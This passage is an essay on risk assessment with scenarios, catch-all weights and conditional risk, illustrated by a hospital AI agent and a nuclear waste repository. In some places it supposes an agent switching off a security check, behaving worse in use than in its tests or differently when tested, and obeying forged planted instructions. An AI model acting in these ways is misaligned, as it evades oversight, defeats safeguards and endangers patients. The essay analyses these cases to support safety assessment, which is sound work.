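A deeper fault is that Kaplan and Garrick's count is zero partly because analysts add each surprise to the list of scenarios after it happens, which removes it from the catch-all. If surprises happened once a century, 1,000 system-years would contain about ten. The catch-all would still show zero events, and the formula would still give 0.0005, a twentieth of the true rate.

Analysts can fix this by keeping dated copies of the list and counting every event that was missing from the list in force when it happened. Ten such events in 1,000 years give a mean of 0.0105 per year. This may be too high for the present list, since it now includes those ten events. It is still a better starting point than zero, which the analysts would have recorded however many such events had occurred.

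### Counting types seen only once

A method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, and that Good published in 1953, uses records of past incidents. Suppose the managers collect reports of 200 incidents with AI agents in hospitals and sort them into types. Fourteen incidents are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of incidents:

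14 / 200 = 0.07

This works because the next incident relates to the 200 existing reports much as each report relates to the other 199. Fourteen of the reports have a type that appears in none of the others, so each would have surprised somebody who had seen only the rest. Unlike Kaplan and Garrick's count, the count of such reports doesn't return to zero when analysts name a surprise, because the surprise's type still appears only once in the records.

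The estimate is reliable only if future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones. This is doubtful for AI agents, since a new model or new permissions can introduce types of failure that earlier incidents couldn't have included. The share will also be too high if hospitals tend to report unusual incidents and ignore routine ones. Even with perfect records, the count of 14 could easily have been 8 or 20, which would have given 4 or 10 per cent.

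The estimate also depends on how finely the managers sort the incidents. If they treat every difference between incidents as important, each of the 200 will be the only one of its type, and the estimate will be 100 per cent. If they use four very broad types, the estimate will probably be zero. The types should therefore be about as broad as the named scenarios. For example, a planted instruction in a new language is a new kind of message, but it still belongs to the attack scenario.

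Even a good estimate gives only the share of incidents that are of a new type, while a weight is the probability of a kind of year, so the managers also need to know how often incidents happen. If the share is 7 per cent and the hospital expects one incident every two years, it can expect 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035 new types a year, which gives about a 3.4 per cent chance of at least one. If it expects three incidents a year, the chance is about 19 per cent. The managers then have to ask how many of the new types would put the year outside every named scenario, and whether a year could fall outside them all without anyone reporting an incident.

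### Testing the list against an overall forecast

Sometimes a figure exists for the total risk from all causes, including those nobody has described. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate the probability of failure. If an engineer's named scenarios for a new dam add up to one in 10,000, either the dam is much safer than average or the list is incomplete.

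The hospital can use such a figure to calculate a weight. The named scenarios contribute 0.0437 and have a combined weight of 0.95, so their average conditional risk is 0.046. The managers had assumed a conditional risk of 0.3 in the catch-all. Suppose hospitals with similar agents have found that an agent injures at least one patient in 6 per cent of years. The catch-all weight, w, that makes the table agree with this record satisfies:

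0.046 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 0.06

The catch-all scenario's weight is about 0.055. If the record had shown 8 per cent, the weight would be about 0.13. The calculation attributes the whole difference to missing scenarios, but it could equally come from an error in the named ones, such as too low a conditional risk for the quiet year. The calculation also needs a record from comparable systems, which a new technology lacks.

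Central banks have a similar problem. They publish narrative scenarios without probabilities, and separate forecasts that give a probability for every level of growth without a narrative. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) connect the two in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*. They treat each scenario as a range of possible growth rates and search for the weights that bring the mixture of scenarios closest to a reference forecast, and if even the best mixture fits badly, the set of scenarios has gaps.

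Adrian and colleagues tested the set of scenarios that US Federal Reserve staff prepared in December 2007, shortly before a severe recession. One reference forecast came from the New York Fed, whose staff were worried about the financial markets. Converted to the measure of growth that Adrian and colleagues use, it gave a 25 per cent chance that the economy would shrink in 2008. The other, from a survey of professional forecasters, gave 7 per cent.

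Against the New York forecast, the best mixture achieved an overlap of 69 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the staff's central projection alone. Most of the shortfall was in bad outcomes, because even the worst scenario, a credit crunch, had the economy shrinking by only 0.4 per cent. Against the survey, the overlap was 75 per cent, and the scenarios weren't optimistic enough. The crunch scenario received a weight of 0.24 against the New York forecast and 0.01 against the survey. An assessor can therefore use the method to find missing outcomes only if the reference forecast includes them, and one who had trusted the survey would have seen no need for a worse scenario.

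In the method of Adrian and colleagues, a high weight means that a scenario helps to reproduce the reference forecast. They warn that the weights are generally not probabilities. The weights become probabilities only if the scenarios form a partition and the same model produced both the scenarios and the forecast.

A set of scenarios with gaps can be given a "backstop" scenario, a deliberately wide distribution built from the others. Its middle value is the median of the other scenarios' middle values, and its range runs from their lowest lower bound to their highest upper bound. For the seven alternatives of December 2007, if each is as uncertain as the central projection, the backstop has a middle value of 1.6 per cent growth and a range of −1.6 to 3.1 per cent, with a 15 per cent chance of a result below that range and a 15 per cent chance of one above it.

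A backstop improves the fit but doesn't describe what would happen. Adrian and colleagues often prefer to find out which risks are missing, write new scenarios for them and run the test again. A backstop also covers less than a catch-all. It allows for growth worse than any scenario predicted, but it comes from the same scenarios and measures the same quantity, so it can't represent a kind of harm that nobody was measuring. At the hospital, a backstop could represent an unusually bad attack but not an event unlike any in the named scenarios.

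### When the assessment itself is wrong

A catch-all deals with gaps in the list, but the assessment can also contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it is really the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader needs is:

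P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and that, if it is, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which makes the total about 100 times the reported figure. Nearly all of the reader's estimate comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a more precise main calculation would barely change it.

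A 1 in 1,000 chance probably understates how likely the report is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on biomedical papers, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

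Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. At the hospital, the theory might be that the agent treats all messages alike, and the model might be the event tree for planted instructions. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric, a mistake that more work on the theory would not have revealed.

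One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported figure is extremely low, almost any other figure is higher. They accept the objection for ordinary risks, but there the correction hardly matters. If the hospital's managers think there is a 5 per cent chance that their assessment is flawed, and would put the risk at 0.10 in that case, the total rises only from 0.0587 to 0.0608.

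No argument can rule out its own failure, but a second argument that supports the same conclusion with different reasoning reduces the chance that every argument has failed, provided that the two don't share data or assumptions.

A flawed argument is different from a missing scenario. Suppose the assessment put the conditional risk in the quiet year at 0.01 when the evidence supported 0.10. The year then turns out as described, with the usual model and no attack, but the correct total risk was 0.121. Giving the catch-all more weight would have been the wrong remedy, because nothing outside the list happened. An unlisted scenario can occur even when every figure in the table is correct for the future it describes.

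"Our assessment is wrong" can't have its own line in the table, because the assessment could be wrong in a quiet year or during an attack, so the line would overlap with all the others. The managers should finish the table, including the catch-all, and then apply Ord and colleagues' formula to the total. They should define a sound argument as one whose figures are right for the list as it stands. If they also count an incomplete list as a flaw, they will include the missing scenarios twice, once in the catch-all and again in the formula.

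### Revising the weight after a surprise

At the end of April, the hospital's agent starts exchanging messages with an AI agent at a drug wholesaler. Each treats the other's replies as requests, and together they cancel a week's order of insulin. Staff notice in time. The model's supplier hasn't replaced it and nobody has attacked the hospital, so the event fits no named scenario.

Ordinary Bayesian updating only moves probability between hypotheses that are already on the list. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, extend it to hypotheses that nobody has thought of. They add a catch-all hypothesis and, because nobody can say exactly what it predicts, they describe it with a set of probability assignments. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn divide the catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all. The probabilities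 of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another.

They also let old evidence count for the new hypothesis. Once the hospital has a scenario called "agents interfere with each other", somebody should search the logs for earlier cancelled orders that staff had attributed to human error. These may show that the scenario is more common than a single event suggests.

Suppose the managers give the new scenario a weight of 0.025 for the next twelve months and a conditional risk of 0.1. If they take the 0.025 from the catch-all and change nothing else, the total risk falls from 0.0587 to 0.0537. The hospital would then seem safer because something unforeseen had gone wrong.

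The managers should file the surprise and also count it as evidence of how often surprises happen. Their weight of 0.05 matched a record of ten system-years without a surprise. If the other hospitals have added nothing to that record, there is now one surprise in ten years and four months, and the same formula gives 1.5/10.33, or about 0.145 a year. The managers set aside 0.025 for a repetition of the newly named event, which leaves 0.12 for surprises still to come. They then reduce each of the other named weights by a tenth, which keeps the ratios between them the same.

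| Scenario | Weight before | New scenario taken from the catch-all | Catch-all re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Attack only | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| Replacement only | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| Attack and replacement | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Agents interfere with each other | | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Catch-all | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.120 |
| Total risk | 0.0587 | 0.0537 | 0.0778 |

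The catch-all's weight has more than doubled even though the managers have taken a scenario out of it. One event has this much influence because there was so little experience before it. After 1,000 system-years without a surprise, the first one would raise the rate only from 0.0005 to about 0.0015. In an older technology, the catch-all can also shrink as analysts name more of what goes wrong. The Good–Turing share will reflect this if fewer and fewer incidents are the only one of their type.

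The new weight also affects the choice between options. The improved version of the restricted agent was sure to be safer than the staff only while the catch-all's weight stayed below about 7 per cent. At 12 per cent this is no longer certain, so the managers have to consider the weights they had been able to ignore.

Assessors shouldn't wait for a complete surprise before revising the weight of the catch-all scenario. If the agent begins to behave oddly and the staff rule out an attack, a replacement and interference from another agent, those explanations become less likely and the catch-all becomes more likely. An anomaly that the staff close as "cause unknown" should count towards the catch-all, but for less than a complete surprise, because some such anomalies turn out to have ordinary causes.

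## Judging safety inside each scenario as if it had occurred

Once the assessors have settled the weights, they should set them aside and estimate how likely the agent is to injure a patient if a given scenario occurs. The chance of the scenario occurring has no bearing on this estimate. The assessors account for that chance later, when they multiply by the weight, and they should count it only once.

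This rule is easy to break without noticing. Suppose one of the hospital's assessors is scoring an attack combined with a replacement, which has a weight of 0.04 and a conditional risk of 0.5. The combination seems far-fetched, so the assessor finds 0.5 alarmist and writes 0.05. The row now contributes 0.002 to the total instead of 0.020. The assessor has discounted the scenario twice for being unlikely, once in the conditional risk and again in the weight.

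The table shows a more thorough version of the mistake, in which the assessor also multiplies the conditional risk of every unusual scenario by its weight. The starting figures are from before the surprise in April.

| Scenario | Weight | Conditional risk | Correct contribution | Discounted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.00690 |
| Attack only | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.0120 | 0.00072 |
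| Replacement only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.0048 | 0.00077 |
| Attack and replacement | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.0200 | 0.00080 |
| Catch-all | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 | 0.00075 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0587 | 0.00994 |

The second discount multiplies each scenario's contribution by the scenario's weight again, so the replacement's contribution shrinks about sixfold and the combination's shrinks 25-fold. The mistake therefore shrinks the contributions of the least likely scenarios the most, and here those scenarios account for most of the risk.

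Judging the risk inside a scenario can require probabilities for the different forms the scenario could take. For example, an attack might be a minor leak, with a risk of 0.025, or it might shut down the pharmacy system, with a risk of 0.9. If four in five attacks are minor leaks and the rest are shutdowns, the conditional risk of the attack scenario is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.20. To calculate this, the assessors need to know what share of attacks are shutdowns, but not how common attacks are.

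### Working through one scenario

The assessors first fix the scenario's facts. They then determine which safeguards would still work and which evidence would still be valid, and finally they estimate the harm.

In the combined scenario, the supplier replaces the model in June, and over the next few weeks an outsider sends ten forged support messages asking for changes to a table of drug doses. The facts should include whatever is likely to be true if the scenario has occurred, not just an ordinary year with ten messages added. An outsider who attacks just after a replacement has probably been watching the hospital, and probably writes better messages than the average attacker.

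Three safeguards can stop a message from changing the dose table: the filter, the agent's own refusal and the approval by staff. Tosoni and colleagues describe how repository engineers give each barrier a job and a measurable target. The clay around a canister, for example, should have a density between 1,800 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre and stay below 100°C. Analysts can then check which targets a scenario violates. The hospital could set similar targets, such as the share of forged messages that the filter must block.

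The assessors set aside the head of IT's three clean months and the supplier's tests because both concern the old model. They still give some weight to the staff's record of refusing bad changes, but in June the staff have an unusual number of requests to approve.

In an example with invented figures, the filter misses half of these messages, the agent obeys 40% of those that get through, and staff approve half of the resulting changes. Each message then has a 0.10 chance of changing the dose table, and ten messages have a 0.65 chance of changing it at least once. If a changed table injures somebody three times out of four, the conditional risk is 0.49, close to the managers' original guess. Treating the ten messages as independent probably overstates the risk, since staff who refuse the first forged request may become suspicious of the others.

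In the ordinary event tree, the same three failures had probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. With those figures, the conditional risk would have been 0.0075, which is 65 times lower.

### Why safeguards fail together

The risk in that calculation rose so much because one set of circumstances weakened all three safeguards, though none got worse by more than a factor of eight.

Safeguards can fail independently in ordinary years and still fail together in a particular scenario. Suppose a hospital's message filter and approval system are each out of order on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons. Both should fail on the same day about once in 27 years, and the hospital may well have no record of it happening. But both systems let in anyone with an administrator's password. If attackers obtain that password in three attacks out of ten, the chance that both safeguards fail in an attack is at least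 0.3, which is 3,000 times the one-in-10,000 chance on an ordinary day. Records from years without an attack would not reveal this shared weakness, however many years they covered, because nobody exploits it in those years.

As in an event tree, the assessors need the chance that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed, but in this scenario rather than in ordinary years. To estimate it, they can check each pair of safeguards for things both depend on, such as electricity, the same supplier or the attention of the same two people on a night shift. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, for example, burned cables belonging to several safety systems.

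Failures can also affect each other. In Tosoni and colleagues' example repository, flowing groundwater can wash away some of the clay buffer, and the resulting cavities then affect the flow. An assessor who judged the water and the clay separately, assuming each time that the other was in its normal state, would miss this interaction.

### Which evidence still counts

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must specify the conditions under which its argument is valid, including what it assumes about the safeguards. The paper's sketch for an AI model allows for a year of improvements from better prompting and tools, plus some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new case. A scenario can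 also take a system outside the conditions of its safety case, and the assessors then have to work out which evidence still applies.

What assessors can infer from even a long failure-free record depends on what else they know. For somebody with no other information, *n* hours of failure-free running gives roughly even odds of another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that somebody already 95 per cent confident that the system had no critical faults can expect about ten times *n* failure-free hours. That earlier confidence comes from knowing how engineers designed and checked the system, and assessors can't use it inside a scenario that supposes a serious hidden fault.

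The problem is worst in scenarios where the tests are misleading. The hospital had considered one, in which the agent behaves worse at work than its tests suggest. If the agent's fault in that scenario is equally likely to be mild, with a conditional risk of 0.05, or severe, with a conditional risk of 0.5, the average risk before any test is 0.275.

The agent then passes a safety test. If mildly faulty agents pass 90 per cent of the time and severely faulty ones only 10 per cent, the fault is now probably mild and the conditional risk falls to 0.095. Those pass rates assume that the test is reliable. If both kinds pass equally often in this scenario, the result can't distinguish between them and the risk stays at 0.275. A pass may still lower the scenario's weight, as it did when the managers assigned likelihoods, but it doesn't then change the risk within the scenario.

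The assessors therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the tests, such as firm limits on what the agent can reach, or records that other people keep of the results of its work. Without such evidence, the conditional risk should stay high, however many tests the agent has passed.

Physicists faced a similar difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Most of them dismissed the danger from tiny black holes because theory predicted that any black hole would evaporate at once. Critics asked what would happen if the theory was wrong. Ord and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis that gave three arguments in response. The first was that several theories predict evaporation. The second was that black holes that didn't evaporate would also be unable to lose their electric charge quickly, which they would have to do to be dangerous. The third assumed that the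 first two had failed. In that case, cosmic rays would also create such black holes in dense stars, and any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago. Because the third argument doesn't rely on evaporation, it still provides some reassurance in the scenario that worried the critics.

### Drills and stress tests

At a weight of 0.04 a year, an attack during a replacement would occur about once in 25 years, so the hospital could wait a long time to learn from experience how it would cope. A drill can recreate much of the scenario in an afternoon, which makes drills some of the best evidence for a conditional risk.

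The security officer might install the replacement model on a copy of the hospital's systems and send it 20 forged messages. If the filter misses nine and the agent obeys four of those, the assessors can compare the observed rates, 0.45 and 0.44, with their guesses of 0.5 and 0.4. The estimates remain rough, because one different response among the nine would change the second rate by 0.11. The assessors also can't use the drill to estimate the scenario's weight, because the officer decided when it would happen.

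Drills test people as well as software. The managers may assume that staff can stop the agent within five minutes, then find in a drill that it takes 40 because only one person on duty knows the procedure. Staff usually do better when they know a drill is coming, so an unannounced drill gives a more realistic figure, though a hospital can make a drill only so realistic without endangering its patients.

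The hospital could also run stress tests, as banks and aircraft makers do, for example by switching off the filter and checking whether the remaining safeguards prevent harm. Removing one safeguard at a time shows how much the others depend on it, but not how they behave if all of them weaken together, so at least one test should combine the failures the scenario would bring. Stress tests are least useful for a scenario in which the system behaves differently when tested.

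### Drilling into a repository in Ontario

A planned nuclear waste repository in Canada shows how engineers assess harm separately from likelihood. Ontario Power Generation wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste about 680 metres below its Bruce nuclear site. In 2011 it submitted an environmental impact statement and a safety report to the federal authorities. *Postclosure Assessment Modelling of a Deep Geologic Repository* (Walke, Little and Leung, 2015) describes the modelling behind both documents.

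The assessors first calculated doses for the expected evolution of the site. They then supposed that each of four disruptive scenarios had occurred:

- Somebody drills an exploratory borehole into the waste.
- The seals in the access shafts are in far worse condition than planned.
- An old investigation borehole near the repository has a poor seal.
- A vertical fault that nobody had detected runs through the rock nearby.

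Each scenario defeats a different part of the protection. In the drilling scenario, the hole bypasses the rock and the shaft seals, so neither gives much protection. The remaining protection comes from radioactive decay since closure and the small amount of waste that a narrow hole can bring up. The assessors had to estimate how much contaminated gas, mud and rock would reach the surface and how the drilling crew, people nearby and a technician examining the rock core might be exposed to radiation from it. These estimates don't depend on how often people drill.

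The assessors considered likelihood afterwards. In *Postclosure Safety Assessment (V1)*, an earlier version of the analysis, Penfold and Little (2009) estimated that drilling into one of the waste rooms would happen about once in 200,000 years. Walke and colleagues report that the "what if" scenarios gave higher doses than the expected evolution, but that the risk was below the criterion once the assessors accounted for the scenarios' low likelihood.

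Suppose a driller receives 10 millisieverts. A common conversion, 5 per cent per sievert, gives a lifetime chance of fatal cancer of about one in 2,000. Multiplying this by the yearly likelihood of one in 200,000 gives a risk of one in 400 million per year, far below typical repository limits of between one in 100,000 and one in a million. If the assessors had published only the final figure, readers could not have seen the risk to a driller who received that dose.

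Keeping the dose separate is even more useful when the likelihood is uncertain. At a constant rate of one in 200,000 years, somebody would almost certainly drill into the repository within a million years. But Penfold and Little caution that the likelihood of intrusion can't be extrapolated over such long times, since nobody knows what people will drill for or whether they will remember the site. The calculated dose for a given date of drilling doesn't depend on that likelihood, although it still depends on assumptions about the drillers.

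Assessors must judge how pessimistic to make those assumptions. For a British repository for low-level waste, *An Assessment of the Radiological Impact of Human Intrusion* took a "cautiously realistic" approach to both the intrusion cases and their parameters. This gives a more believable dose estimate than combining worst-case assumptions, but less assurance that the true dose couldn't be higher.

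In *Comments on to Develop a Deep Geologic Repository for Radioactive Waste*, a submission sponsored by Sierra Club Canada, Thompson (2013) argued that the Canadian proposal neglected malevolent acts. Better dose calculations for the existing scenarios couldn't meet this objection. I think the omission matters for conditional risk as well as for completeness. The accidental case can't stand in for the deliberate one, because a crew that hits waste by accident will probably stop once it realises what has happened, while somebody who wants the waste will carry on.

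A federal Joint Review Panel found in its *Environmental Assessment Report* (2015) that the project was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm. Ontario Power Generation abandoned the project in 2020 after the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site, voted against it.

### Harm in a future nobody has described

The catch-all scenario specifies no facts to assume, so assessors can't begin the usual steps. The hospital's managers gave it a conditional risk of 0.3 without explaining why. Several methods would be better, but each makes the assessment somewhat less realistic.

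The first is a bounding assessment, in which the assessors ignore the cause and ask what is the most harm the agent could do with its permissions. An agent with full access could alter every dose table in the hospital, so the chance of at least one injury would be close to 1. The bound helps compare sizes of harm, since an agent that can reach one ward can't directly injure patients in ten. But it gives little information about what would probably happen. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, also shows that the worst-case assumption for one question can be optimistic for another. At the hospital, assuming that a surprise shuts the agent down immediately is pessimistic about lost service but optimistic about wrong doses.

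A bound also holds only if the model behind it is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Even the most extreme value in their model was not pessimistic enough, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts can have the right general theory and still build a model that is too narrow.

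The second way relies on safeguards that work whatever the cause. Staff who notice strange behaviour can stop the agent and restore yesterday's data without knowing what went wrong. Suppose they notice in time in 70 per cent of surprises, stop the agent in 95 per cent of those, and undo the damage in 90 per cent of the cases where they stop it. All three steps then succeed about 60 per cent of the time. If three-quarters of the remaining 40 per cent lead to an injury, the conditional risk is 0.30. For the restricted agent, which can't reach the pharmacy system, perhaps only three in ten of these failures lead to an injury, which gives 0.12.

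These figures match the managers' guesses, but now people can challenge the parts or test them with a drill. The main weakness is assuming that the safeguards work regardless of the cause. An unforeseen event might corrupt the backups too, or cause harm so slowly that yesterday's data are already wrong. Limits on access are usually the most reliable safeguard, because they work even if nobody notices the problem.

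A third estimate comes from past surprises. In the hospital's file of 200 incidents, 14 were the only one of their type. If three of those injured a patient, the share is 3/14, or about 0.21. This share depends on which incidents were reported, and hospitals may be more likely to report an unusual incident if somebody was hurt. Earlier agents probably also had fewer permissions, so their surprises may have been milder than the next one will be.

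When nothing else is defensible, the assessors can assume that harm is certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, study a related problem, an expert who isn't completely sure of a claim about a system's reliability. If the expert claims a failure probability of at most y and has a doubt of x that this is true, the most pessimistic reading is that the system always fails whenever the claim is wrong:

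P(failure) ≤ x + y − xy

An expert who is 99 per cent sure that the probability is at most one in 100,000 can then guarantee only that it is at most about one in 100, and nearly all of that figure comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Applied to the catch-all, the same assumption sets the conditional risk to 1, so the scenario adds its whole weight to the total risk. This cannot be an underestimate, but it makes the full-access and restricted agents look equally dangerous in the catch-all, so the hospital gets no credit there for the restriction.

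A backup argument can avoid this extreme. In a talk, Strigini (2025) considered a developer who has a strong main claim and also a weaker bound that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. If the developer is 99 per cent confident in a main claim of one accident in 10 million missions, the pessimistic bound is about one in 100 without a backup, and about one in 900,000 with a backup bound of one in 10,000 that certainly holds. The backup would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see one, and Strigini thinks they are right. It helps most at the start and adds nothing after enough safe operation.

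The assessors can also work backwards from the risk they could accept. For the collider, Ord and colleagues took 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit and one in 10,000 as the chance that the safety argument was flawed. The chance of destroying the Earth, if the argument was flawed, would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument. Assessors can use this method to work out how low a conditional risk their evidence must support, but not to estimate the risk itself.

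### Signs that nobody assumed the scenario

An assessor can follow every step and still estimate harm for an ordinary year instead of assuming the scenario has occurred. The clearest sign is an explanation that mentions how unlikely the scenario is. For example, "We put the harm at 0.05 because attackers rarely target hospitals" lowers the harm estimate for a reason that should affect only the scenario's weight.

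Suspiciously good luck is another sign. In many written scenarios, somebody spots the attack the same afternoon it begins, for no stated reason. If two people are on duty on a night shift, the scenario should include a reason for one of them to be looking at the dose tables. When the filter has the same failure rate in every scenario, or the same test report supports every conditional risk, the assessors have probably copied their estimates for the quiet year into the other rows.

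Repository studies develop the scenarios first and calculate their consequences in a separate phase. The hospital can go further by giving the two jobs to different people. Those who estimate the harm receive no weights, only a page of facts for each scenario, written as if it had happened last month. If the hospital is too small for that, the managers can ask each assessor to suppose that the scenario's weight is 0.9 and estimate the harm again. If the estimate rises, for example from 0.05 to 0.5, the assessor had included the likelihood in the first estimate.

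## Combining the results and deciding

The assessors multiply each scenario's weight by its conditional risk, add up the results and compare the total with the risk limit. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to find out how much the verdict depends on the weakest numbers and whether one total is enough to decide on.

In this example the hospital is still deciding whether to let the agent maintain its software for a year, but the harm is now a serious security breach, in which an outsider obtains the records of at least 1,000 patients. The managers will accept a probability of at most 2 per cent. The assessors describe three scenarios. In the first, the agent behaves as it did in its tests. In the second, it takes more shortcuts than the tests showed, such as switching off a security check that slows it down. In the third, outsiders hijack it, which means they get it to follow at least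 one of their instructions. A year with both extra shortcuts and a hijacking counts as a hijacking, so that the scenarios form a partition. The figures are invented.

| Scenario | Weight | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as tested | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| Takes more shortcuts | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.0036 |
| Hijacked by outsiders | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| Catch-all | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.0060 |
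| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0162 |

The total is 1.62 per cent, so the agent passes. But 37 per cent of that total comes from the catch-all, the row with the least evidence.

### Finding the crossing point

The managers can start by changing the catch-all's figures and watching the total. When they change its weight, they scale the named scenarios' weights so that all the weights still sum to 1.

| Change to the catch-all | Total risk |
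|---|---|
| None | 1.62% |
| Left out | 1.05% |
| Weight of 10% | 2.9% |
| Conditional risk of 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Conditional risk of 0.5 | 2.5% |

Two of these changes push the agent over the limit, and the managers would have trouble proving either of them wrong. Working out how large the weight would have to be to change the verdict would be more useful than a long argument about whether it is 3 or 10 per cent.

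Let w be the catch-all's weight, c its conditional risk, L the limit, and r the average conditional risk of the named scenarios, weighted by their likelihoods. Here r is 0.0102 / 0.97, or about 0.0105. The total risk is:

r × (1 − w) + c × w

Setting this equal to L and solving for w gives the crossing point:

w = (L − r) / (c − r) = (0.02 − 0.0105) / (0.20 − 0.0105) ≈ 0.05

The agent fails if the catch-all's weight is above about 5 per cent. The formula applies only when the limit is between r and c. The agent passes at any weight if both are below the limit, and fails at any weight if both are above it.

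The crossing point depends on how dangerous an undescribed future would be:

| Conditional risk in the catch-all | Weight at which the total reaches 2% |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1% |

Managers who can't defend any figure below 1 can therefore approve the agent only if they think the chance of a future that none of the scenarios describes is under about 1 per cent.

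As in the earlier example of a deceptive agent, people needn't agree on the weight, only on which side of the crossing point it falls. Someone who puts the weight at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 4 per cent would both approve the agent at a conditional risk of 0.20. The crossing point also determines how much evidence the managers need. With the method that counts years without a surprise, the average estimate falls below 5 per cent after ten system-years, but the 95 per cent upper limit does so only after about 38. A hospital with 15 system-years without a surprise has some support for approval but can't rule out a weight above 5 per cent.

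Each weight has a crossing point, the value at which the total reaches the limit if the other weights stay the same. The hijacking weight would have to rise from 5 to 9.3 per cent, and the shortcuts weight from 12 to 36 per cent. The managers can therefore stop refining their estimate for shortcuts and work on the other two. However, smaller errors in several weights can add up. With a hijacking weight of 7 per cent and a catch-all weight of 4 per cent, both below their crossing points, the total is just over the 2 per cent limit.

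### What a single total hides

The total risk of 1.62 per cent doesn't show which scenarios produce it. Reactor engineers use two measures for this, and a bachelor's thesis, *Identifying risky scenarios in nuclear waste management using Bayesian networks* (Nybergh, 2021), applies them to scenarios. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the scenario occurs divided by the total risk. Risk reduction worth is the total risk divided by the risk if the scenario does not occur. For the hospital's catch-all scenario, these are 12.3 and 1.5, so the risk would be about 12 times as high if an undescribed future occurred, and about a third lower if such futures were ruled out.

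The two measures can rank scenarios differently. Nybergh used a model of a planned waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. One factor in the model is how easily water passes through the concrete. If it passes very easily, the risk is 1.75 times the average, the highest ratio for any setting of this factor. But preventing that alone would reduce the risk by only an eighth. Preventing both very easy and very slow flow would nearly halve it. Medium flow was the safest, so engineers who assumed that slower is always safer would have protected against the wrong thing.

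The total also treats every serious breach as equally bad. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They would draw a curve instead. The analyst lists the scenarios from least to most damaging and, for each level of damage, plots the combined probability of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve starts at the probability of any damage and ends at the worst possible damage.

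Suppose the hospital has 91,000 patients and can store their records in two ways. With separate databases, there is a 1.2 per cent chance of a breach that exposes 1,000 records and a 0.4 per cent chance of one that exposes 10,000. With a single, better protected database, there is a 1.56 per cent chance of a breach that exposes 1,000 records and a 0.04 per cent chance of one that exposes all 91,000.

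| | Separate databases | Single database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least 1,000 records | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Chance of losing at least 10,000 records | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Chance of losing all 91,000 records | 0 | 0.04% |
| Expected number of records lost | 52 | 52 |

The chance of a breach is the same for both, and so is the expected loss. A manager who saw only those two figures would have no reason to prefer either option. The rows in between show that the single database makes a large breach ten times less likely but allows a total one. The two curves cross, and Kaplan and Garrick say that when this happens, nobody can readily say which risk is bigger. The managers have to decide how much worse a total breach would be than a large one.

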